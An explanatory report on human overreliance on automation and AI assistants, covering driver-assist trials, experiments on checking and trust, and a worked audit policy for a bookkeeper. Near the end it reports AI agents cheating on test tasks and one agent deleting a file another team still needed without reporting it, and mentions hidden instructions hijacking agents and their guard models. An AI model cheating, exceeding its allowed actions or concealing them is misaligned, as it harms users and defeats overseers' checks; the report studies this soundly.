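Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B. But group A's drivers had been unusually careful with the new system at first, and by the end they were only about as distracted with it as without it. The increase in their hands-off driving is less reassuring. They had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of the time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2 percent in the last two.

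Group B's distraction rate with Pilot Assist on ended well above its rate when driving by hand, but this result rests on only 0.6 hours of usable video from the last two weeks. The final rate of 24.7 percent amounts to about nine minutes of distraction, which could come from one or two drivers eating breakfast. Group A's results don't independently confirm earlier work, because its drivers had already supplied the data for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*.

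In group C, distraction was high from the start and stayed at about a third of the time throughout the month, so attention was stable but low. These drivers had later software, with steering that stayed on more continuously and more urgent warnings. They also drove more on highways, and their training had emphasized the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan said the researchers couldn't say for sure whether the software explained the differences. Nobody knows whether the other groups would eventually have become as distracted.

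Each group used a single software version, so improvements to the system can't explain the changes within groups A and B. The drivers' experience with the system can't justify much of these changes either. In the first two weeks, group A's usable video shows only 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist, about ten minutes per driver. Even if the drivers used it several times as much, they couldn't have learned that it was safe to look away. The increase in hands-off driving in group A is therefore good evidence of drift. The increase in distraction is weaker evidence, because group A also became more distracted when driving manually, perhaps as the drivers got used to the car and the cameras.

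Across the three groups, the odds that drivers were using automatic speed control or Pilot Assist were about 10 percent lower in the second half of the trial, so they weren't moving towards full reliance in every respect. People can use a system less and still pay less attention when they do use it.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car monitored drivers' attention by sensing small movements of the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it displayed a silent reminder. If the driver ignored the reminder, the car gave louder alerts, and eventually it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

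| Week | First reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

The drivers learned to answer reminders before the alerts escalated. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although a single driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. But the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel, measured from ten seconds before a first reminder to ten seconds after it, rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth.

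First reminders levelled off in the last two weeks, and attention may have too, but the number of reminders is a rough measure of attention because drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before about half of them. The researchers analyzed drivers' behavior only around the alerts, and a month is too short to tell whether the levelling off would last.

The increase in hands-off time looks like drift, since a few weeks without a crash is little evidence that Autopilot can manage alone. Over the same period, drivers were also getting better at the one thing the car checked. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that. Similarly, a bookkeeper whose software made her tick a box marked "reviewed" for every expense might tick it faster each month while her record still showed every check as completed.

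## Experiments that tried to keep reliance at the right level

Researchers have tried to correct people's reliance on AI by changing how people check its answers, the assistant itself, or the reward for being right. Almost all of their experiments lasted a single session, usually well under an hour. They show what changes reliance in the short term, but give little evidence about whether the change lasts.

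### Making checks cheaper

By the basic rule, people should check more when checking gets easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

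On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were laborious to solve by hand, it reduced overreliance. A written version of the path ("left, up, right" and so on) did no better than no explanation, because it took so much effort to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as money restored some caution in the "I don't know" experiments.

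Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations failed in many earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. But their own highlighted paths had a visible flaw whenever the answer was wrong, and a chatbot's explanations don't always have one. If an assistant wrongly tells the bookkeeper that a cost is deductible, its explanation may be easy to read and contain nothing that looks wrong.

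In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to do a task closer to office work, judging whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30 percent of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the two rows above them and the error rate.

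| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The paragraphs saved time, and people who used them caught about as many errors as those with the full article. But they also rejected more right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs were sometimes too little to confirm that an answer was right. The bookkeeper's software could similarly show the relevant line of a receipt next to each suggested category, with the whole receipt one click away.

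Software can also save effort by pointing people to the outputs that most need checking. *U-Lens* (2026) describes a tool that does this for long answers from language models. Participants were limited to five checks, and with an ordinary interface they used an average of 1.75 on statements without errors, compared with 0.13 with the tool. But a bookkeeper who checked only flagged items would learn nothing about errors among the unflagged ones.

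Uncertainty ratings may help in a similar way. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no ratings used the internet on 48 percent of the questions the model got right and 57 percent of those it got wrong. When people saw one rating for each answer as a whole, the figures were 38 and 53 percent. The ratings didn't significantly change how much people checked overall, but they may have helped people skip checking right answers.

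### Handing the check to a second AI

The third group in the experiment by Irons and colleagues expected that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the same model had produced both the answers and the explanations, and it had been instructed to justify each answer in its explanation. Although it sometimes identified an error anyway, participants caught only about 41 percent of the wrong answers, and they trusted the AI that had extracted the facts more than the other groups did (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3).

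These participants worked quickly but didn't find more errors per hour. At the speeds and detection rates in the table, an hour of checking would uncover about 17 errors with the AI explanation, 17 with the full article and 26 with the three paragraphs.

A checker told to look for errors could do much better, and it doesn't get tired. The classifier in Claude Code blocked dangerous commands far more often than the paid testers refused them. But *Sherlock* (2025) found that having an AI verify a single output could multiply the cost of producing it by up to 53 and the delay by up to 29.

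False alarms are another drawback, and they matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a checker flags 80 percent of wrong expense categories and 10 percent of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 categories are wrong, it raises 240 correct alarms and 70 false ones. If only 20 are wrong, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI tools that look for false citations, concludes for this reason that such tools are useful mainly where errors are common or a person reviews the alarms. A conventional program with no language model performed about as well as some of the AI tools at a tiny fraction of the cost. The bookkeeper might likewise do better with a simple rule that compares each sum with the one on the receipt.

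A user who checks one AI with another must also decide how far to trust the checker. One graduate student interviewed by Viana and colleagues opened several models at once and compared their answers. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two assistants each get 5 percent of yes/no tax questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 0.25 percent of questions, and an answer they agree on is wrong about 0.3 percent of the time. If they share 60 percent of their errors, an answer they agree on is wrong about 3.1 percent of the time.

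The user may not notice the difference. The independent assistants would disagree on 9.5 percent of questions and the similar ones on only 4 percent, so the similar pair would seem more dependable even though it is less useful. Looking into the disagreements would never reveal the shared errors, so to find them she has to check some of the answers on which both assistants agree.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) warn in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that an attacker who can mislead an AI agent with hidden instructions may be able to mislead the model that guards it in the same way. They add that even a perfect checker would lack information the user never gave, such as which old files she still needs. They conclude that people must keep a role in approving what agents do, and point out that in April 2026 none of 21 agent products relied on a language model alone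 to judge whether an action was safe. That evidence has been weaker since Claude Code made auto mode its default in August, but the argument about missing information still holds.

### Making people think before they accept

Making an answer easy to check doesn't help people who accept it without thinking of checking. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt this quick acceptance. They come from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

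Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In one design, people answered first and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

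When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing designs followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who saw its suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the other group. But people with no AI were right on 49 percent of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. Making people answer first worked no better than making them wait or click for the suggestion.

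Forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right, which the overall results conceal. Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72 to 67 percent. If this loss and the gain when the AI was wrong stayed the same size, forcing would reduce overall accuracy for any AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This rough estimate suggests that a bookkeeper whose assistant gets 5 percent of items wrong should use forcing only for tasks such as payments, where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

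In this experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. A clearer pattern was that participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings might therefore choose one that encourages overreliance.

The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoy effortful thinking. Among other people, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance.

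Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites a study in which participants saw only part of an AI's solution and had to work out the rest. These participants relied on wrong answers less than people who got no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still.

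Plans seem a promising place to make people think, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing projects, some of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

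The paper's abstract says that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, but it did significantly better only when compared with the what-if question, not with having no question. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people, the assumptions question made people less accurate. That analysis also reversed which projects were hard to judge, so it may contain a coding mistake. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination didn't make them significantly more accurate.

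These results don't show what happens once forcing becomes routine. Buçinca and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes. Over several months, a user might learn to enter any first answer just to see the AI's, or to look at her phone during the 30-second wait. The Tesla drivers similarly learned to satisfy their car's attention monitor.

### Adapting the assistant to the user's trust

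If forcing helps some people and hinders others, an assistant might do better by adapting to each user. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats how much a person enjoys effortful thinking as an important difference to adapt to. But that trait is stable, while a user's trust can change from one answer to the next.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, based their remedy on these changes. Doctors diagnosed a series of 30 patients from written symptoms. For each patient, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Other participants did the same with school science questions.

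In cases where the AI disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis, doctors accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. These figures are imprecise because the study included only 20 doctors. They also don't show that trust caused the differences, because doctors who trust an AI more may be less sure of their own diagnoses.

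To correct this, the assistant argued against the user's current leaning. It gave reasons for its answer when trust was 4 or lower, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Across the three settings, the supporting reasons reduced wrongful rejections by 13 to 31 percent when trust was low, and the opposing reasons reduced wrongful acceptances by 10 to 23 percent when trust was high. Giving either kind of reason all the time worked less well, and constant supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

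Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated AI with a real language model for the science questions. At moments of very low or very high trust, people who got the adaptive reasons made the right final decision 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for people who didn't. Each group had 30 people. These comparisons are less certain because the reasons could change later trust, so the low-trust moments in one group were not necessarily similar to those in the other.

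Another version changed only the timing. A compulsory ten-second pause when trust was high reduced wrongful acceptances, but a message saying the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, did not reduce wrongful rejections. The message was also false, since the AI did no extra reasoning, and a user who discovered this would have good reason to trust the AI less.

This method would be hard to use in an ordinary assistant, which has no direct measure of how much its user trusts it. The best estimate of trust from the interaction alone correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and no method identified moments of high or low trust well. Asking users for a rating after every expense would soon become tedious.

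Trust of 9 out of 10 also isn't always too high. It was too high for the simulated AI, which was right 64 or 71 percent of the time. But if the bookkeeper's assistant were right on 98 percent of expenses, her trust of 9 might be reasonable, and repeated arguments against its answers could lead her to reject good ones. To calibrate her trust, the assistant would have to compare it with its own record on the task.

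### Lowering trust without changing reliance

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tried to make researchers more careful by showing them the evidence for each claim. Their interface, also called PaperTrail, splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each one with passages from scientific papers. It marks claims that have no support and shows what the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used it to edit a draft written by a language model, and edited another draft with an ordinary interface that linked answers to sources.

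The researchers who took part trusted the model less with PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 out of 7) than with the ordinary interface (4.22), but they relied on it about as much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how similar the edited text was to the original draft, with 1 meaning no changes. The average similarity was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable, and some complained of clutter and slow responses.

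Time pressure probably explains part of this gap between attitude and behaviour. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and one said they relied on the AI more because of the time limit. Participants may have doubted the draft but had no time to fix it, which fits Lee and See's account of trust.

The measure of reliance is also crude. One participant checked the model's answers by asking it questions and then edited nothing, which counts as full reliance. Someone who checked every claim and found them all correct would get the same score as someone who read nothing. The experiment had 26 participants whose editing varied widely, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

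Even with these weaknesses, the result is a reason to doubt that changing trust is a good way to control reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead avoided features known to affect trust and changed only the effort and the pay, and reliance changed. Srinivasan and Thomason used trust to decide when to step in, but they did so by giving people information or time. Trust may therefore be more useful as a sign that someone needs help than as the thing to change.

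Trust and reliance are often correlated. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. But accepting answers may itself increase trust, because people who have accepted most of an AI's answers may infer that it is accurate. If so, a warning that made the bookkeeper more suspicious might by itself have little effect on how much she checks, whereas an extra half hour and receipts that open beside the expenses could lead her to check more.

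### Planting errors to keep people alert

Even a bookkeeper with enough time may miss errors because they are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

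People gave up searching sooner when tools were rare. Later work by Wolfe's group found that they also became more willing to answer "no". When targets were common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. The detection rate in the basic rule therefore depends on how common targets are, and it may fall as an assistant improves and its errors become rarer.

Airports respond to this problem with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners see threats more often as a result, and they find out right afterwards whether they caught each planted one, feedback that real bags rarely provide. Unlike the other remedies, this one has been in daily use for years, though long use alone doesn't show how much it improves detection.

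Planted errors take time to check, so they are worth adding only if catching more real errors saves more time than that. Suppose 1 percent of the bookkeeper's items are wrong and her detection rates match Wolfe's. To raise the share of errors to 10 percent, her software would have to add 10 false items to every 100 real ones, which would take her 20 minutes to check at 2 minutes each. Her detection rate would rise from 70 to 84 percent, so she would catch 0.14 more real errors per 100 real items. That would save about 8 minutes on expenses, where a missed error wastes 60 minutes, which is too little to justify the checking, but 84 minutes on payments, where a missed error wastes 600.

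These figures are based on the assumption that reading receipts is like searching a picture, which may be wrong. Anthropic's test with AI agents can't show whether repeatedly planting dangerous commands and giving feedback would make people more alert, because it included only one such command per tester.

Planted errors also have to resemble the assistant's real ones. If they all contain absurd sums, the bookkeeper will get better at noticing those but may still miss a train fare filed under entertainment. A colleague could reuse real mistakes from past months with new dates and names. After the check, the software would have to remove every planted item, including those she missed, to keep them out of the accounts.

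## A partial-trust policy worked out with numbers

The bookkeeper can turn her habits into a policy by deciding in advance what she will check, how she will pick it, and which results would make her change the policy. As an invented example, suppose she has 100 tasks a week that her assistant could do.

### Sorting the work

She first sorts the work by how much a missed error would cost and how long a check takes.

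| Work | Items a week | Minutes lost to a missed error | Minutes to check | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 10 | 600 | 2 | Checks every one before the money leaves |
| Expense categories | 50 | 60 | 2 | Checks ten at random |
| Letters | 35 | 20 | 2 | Reads 30 at random each quarter |
| Tax figures | 5 | 600 | 10 | Looks them up herself |

At ten payments a week, she would need about 90 weeks of clean checks to show that payments no longer need checking, so she plans to check them all indefinitely.

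She looks up tax figures herself because the only good way to check the assistant's answer is to read the tax authority's page, which gives her the figure anyway. The assistant would save her time only if she skipped the check, and skipping it would be worthwhile only if the assistant got fewer than 10 / 600, or 1.7 percent, of these figures wrong.

She should write this list down, because Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggests that people don't reliably match their trust to the task.

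Unlike the payment checks, the ten expense checks are mainly a way for her to find out whether the error rate is still below the break-even rate of 4.2 percent. They also catch a few errors.

### Choosing and sizing the audit

She used to check one batch of expenses in five. Under the policy she still checks a fifth of the expenses, but as single items that a spreadsheet picks at random after the assistant has finished the week's work. Errors often come in clusters. Suppose the assistant misreads one supplier's invoices and gets all ten items wrong in one of the week's five batches. If she checks one whole batch, she has a 20 percent chance of picking the bad one. If she checks ten random items, she has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one error.

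If a share p of the items is wrong and she catches every error she looks at, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if she finds no errors in 60 checks, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. If she finds none in 300, she can say with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent.

But she misses some errors. If she catches a share d of them, clean checks only show that p × d is small, so the limit on the error rate becomes 3/(n × d):

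| Clean random checks | Weeks at ten a week | She catches all errors | She catches 80% | She catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

If her checks catch 80 percent of errors, she needs about 75 clean checks to conclude that the error rate is below 5 percent, and about 375 to conclude that it is below 1 percent. For the 5 percent threshold, she needs about 120 checks if one of them finds an error and 160 if two do.

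To use this correction, the bookkeeper has to measure her own detection rate. The UK's AI Security Institute had the same problem with an automated monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the researchers tested the monitor on cheating that people had identified by hand, and they treat its counts as lower bounds. The bookkeeper can have a colleague slip 20 of the assistant's old mistakes into her audits. If she catches 16, her best estimate is 80 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

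Her detection rate also depends on the kind of error. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected 89 percent of the wrong figures taken from another company's accounts, but only 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds of error. The figures taken from another company left a duplicate in the draft. The planted mistakes should therefore be of several kinds.

### How soon a decline shows

With ten audits a week, a 5 percent error rate and 80 percent detection, she catches an average of 10 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.4 errors a week. She therefore finds the first one after two and a half weeks on average, but has a 13 percent chance of finding none in the first five weeks.

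Whether that is soon enough depends on how much damage the other errors do. For each error she catches, the average number that get past her is

(1 − share audited × detection rate) / (share audited × detection rate)

For expenses this is 0.84 / 0.16, or about five. The error rate isn't in the formula, so if the assistant gets worse, she catches the first error sooner, but about as many have slipped through by then.

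Five missed expense errors waste about five hours, and she can reduce that by checking the unopened items before the end of the year. If she audited only one payment in five, she would also miss five errors for each one she caught, but they would waste more than 50 hours, so she checks every payment. She reads about one letter in fifteen and misses about 18 errors for each one she finds. At 20 minutes each, those 18 errors waste six hours, roughly as much as the expense errors, so the smaller audit is reasonable.

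### Deciding in advance what changes the scope

Without a fixed rule, she would decide how much to check based on her latest experience, which is a poor guide. Suppose the assistant gets 2 percent of expenses wrong, an error rate low enough for her to rely on audits alone. She would still catch at least one error in 48 percent of four-week months. If she went back to checking everything whenever that happened, she would do so about every other month. A month in which she finds no errors is no better a guide, because at a 5 percent error rate she would have one such month in five.

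So she sets two thresholds. She starts a new assistant on a two-week trial, during which she checks all 100 expenses. If she finds no more than two errors, she switches to ten random audits a week. Otherwise, she repeats the trial. She then counts audit errors in blocks of five weeks, or 50 audits, and starts a new trial if she finds a third error within a block.

| True error rate | Chance of passing the two-week trial | Chance that a five-week block sends her back |
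|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 5% |
| 5% | 23% | 32% |
| 10% | 1% | 77% |

These thresholds are looser than the 95 percent standard. She could insist on 75 checks in a row without an error, but an assistant with a 2 percent error rate would achieve that on the first attempt only 30 percent of the time. The looser rule doesn't distinguish well between error rates of 2 percent and 5 percent, but at 5 percent, staying on audits wastes only 16 minutes a week compared with checking everything. At 10 percent it wastes 112 minutes a week, but the third error usually turns up within about four weeks. At 2 percent, a false alarm happens about once every two years and wastes an hour and a half.

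After a single error, she should still look for similar ones, such as errors in other invoices from the same supplier. If the error did far more harm than she had assumed, she should move that kind of expense to the list she always checks. The harm is a reason to raise her estimate of the stakes, but it is little evidence about the error rate.

If the bookkeeper goes a long time without finding an error, the assistant may be good, or she may have stopped reading properly, as the code reviewers may have done, so she should also check herself. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second inspection, rotating reviewers, and showing reviewers their approval rates next to the defects that surface later. The bookkeeper can do the last of these alone. If she caught 16 errors and her accountant later finds four more in items she had audited and passed, she caught at most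 80 percent of the errors in the items she audited.

### Starting again with a new model or a new task

People adjust slowly when a machine changes, as Holland and Neyedli's participants did, so the bookkeeper needs a rule for when to discard her old opinion.

AI models differ enough to justify a partial-trust policy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). These rates differ nearly eightyfold, so nobody can calibrate their trust in AI models as a group.

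Trusting all of a company's models is also too broad. Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two models from the same developer and generation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. The ranking also depends on the task. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest in tests of whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an agent.

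The bookkeeper can't use these percentages in her own calculations, because cheating in a test scenario is different from filing a train fare under entertainment. They are also imprecise, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But they show that one model's record on one task may not hold for another.

One of the test cases also reveals a gap in her audit. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. If her assistant did something similar while sorting expenses, every category could still be right, so she wouldn't find the deletion by checking categories. When an assistant can change or delete files, she has to sample the log of its actions as well as its answers.

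When the model or the work changes, she goes back to the two-week trial and keeps the new results separate. Suppose she had 300 clean audits of the old version and then finds four errors in 50 checks of the new one. The new version has failed 8 percent of her checks, which suggests that a tenth of its answers are wrong if her checks catch 80 percent of errors. Combining the results for both versions would give a misleadingly low rate of 4 in 350, or about 1 percent.

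The trial takes 80 more checks than two weeks of audits, or 160 more minutes. If the maker releases a new version every two months, that adds up to 16 hours a year. She can avoid some of this work by keeping a file of 100 old expenses with the right categories and testing each new version on them first. If the new version gets ten wrong and the maker still offers the old one, she can stay with the old one. If the new version does well, she still needs the trial, because the old expenses may not resemble this month's.

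### Staying able to check

All these sample sizes depend on her continuing to catch 80 percent of the errors she looks at. She may get worse at this if she no longer sorts expenses herself. If she caught only 40 percent, she would take five weeks instead of two and a half to find the first error at a 5 percent error rate, and more than eleven errors would get past her for each one she caught. Because she would record fewer errors, the assistant would seem to have improved.

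Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people to test whether even brief AI use affects later work, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first trial, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, then lost access to it without warning. On the three final problems, they solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

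That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved few of the early problems, and weak participants who had the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. A second trial, which excluded people based on a pretest, found a smaller gap (71 versus 77 percent) and no clear difference in skipping.

In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People who had the chatbot but didn't use it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent for people who never had it. Leaving a chatbot unused is very unlikely to improve anyone's arithmetic, so the more able or more motivated participants probably chose to work alone. The same self-selection may explain part of the difference between answers and hints.

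The trials also lasted about 15 minutes and didn't pay for correct answers, so participants may have been briefly unwilling to work without help rather than less able to. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limit, but its result is useful for designing an audit. In its experiment with logic puzzles, later skill depended more on how much independent reasoning people had kept up than on how often they had asked the AI for help.

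Some of the skills at risk are needed for checking. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers did programming tasks with or without AI. Those who had AI were worse at reading and debugging code afterwards. The engineers were learning something new, though, whereas the bookkeeper already knows how to sort expenses.

Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies are a closer comparison because they were already skilled. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of them afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections to the study: it covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection,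 and other measures of detection did not clearly fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

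The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when researchers retested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it in their other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to the bookkeeper, because she checks the assistant's work during the same weeks she relies on it.

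*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, proposes restoring the practice that AI has displaced. The bookkeeper can build that practice into her audit by reading the receipt for each of the ten items and choosing a category before she looks at the assistant's. Each item then takes four minutes instead of two, which adds 20 minutes a week. Choosing first also keeps the assistant's answer from influencing hers, which a warning alone might not do. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

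### What full reliance and non-use would cost

Suppose an expense takes her 4 minutes by hand, a letter 8, a payment 5 and a tax figure 10, and she makes no errors. Doing all 100 items herself takes 580 minutes a week. Under the policy, she spends 20 minutes on payments, 40 on expense audits, about 5 on letters and 50 on tax figures. The table adds the time she loses to errors, assuming the assistant is equally reliable on every task.

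| Assistant's error rate | Full reliance | Partial-trust policy | All by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64 | 137 | 580 |
| 2% | 254 | 203 | 580 |
| 5% | 635 | 336 | 580 |
| 10% | 1,270 | 425 | 580 |

In the last row, the policy has sent her back to checking every expense.

Full reliance takes the least time if fewer than about 1.4 percent of the answers are wrong, and it is worse than not using the assistant at all if more than about 4.6 percent are. With a very good assistant, the partial-trust policy takes over an hour a week more than full reliance, but it lets her find out if the assistant gets worse. If she refuses to use an assistant with a 2 percent error rate, she loses more than six hours a week.

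### Where the policy breaks down

Some errors are too rare to find by sampling. Suppose one expense in 1,000 comes from a forged invoice that fools the assistant. At ten audits a week, she would catch the first after about two and a half years, and she would need seven years of clean audits to show that the rate was below 0.1 percent. Auditing a larger sample is impractical, so she has to limit the damage. For example, she can cap the amount the assistant may approve and phone any supplier whose bank details have changed.

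The policy also fails when she can't judge the output. She asks the assistant about clauses in her lease, but she isn't a lawyer and might notice only one wrong explanation in ten. Sixty clean checks would then show only that fewer than half of the explanations are wrong. She could pay a solicitor to review a few at random, or use the explanations only to work out what to ask a solicitor.

She may also run out of time for audits, especially in the week before a tax deadline, when she is in a hurry and the expenses may be unusual. If she skips those audits, her record will cover only the easy weeks. She should still have the spreadsheet draw the ten items that week, then check them the week after. That delay is acceptable for expenses but too long for payments.

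If she is short of time every week, she can cut the audit to five items. At a 5 percent error rate, she then finds the first error after five weeks and misses more than eleven for each one she catches, which wastes about eleven and a half hours. If she can't check five, she should delegate fewer expenses, because without any audit she wouldn't know whether the assistant was still saving her time.
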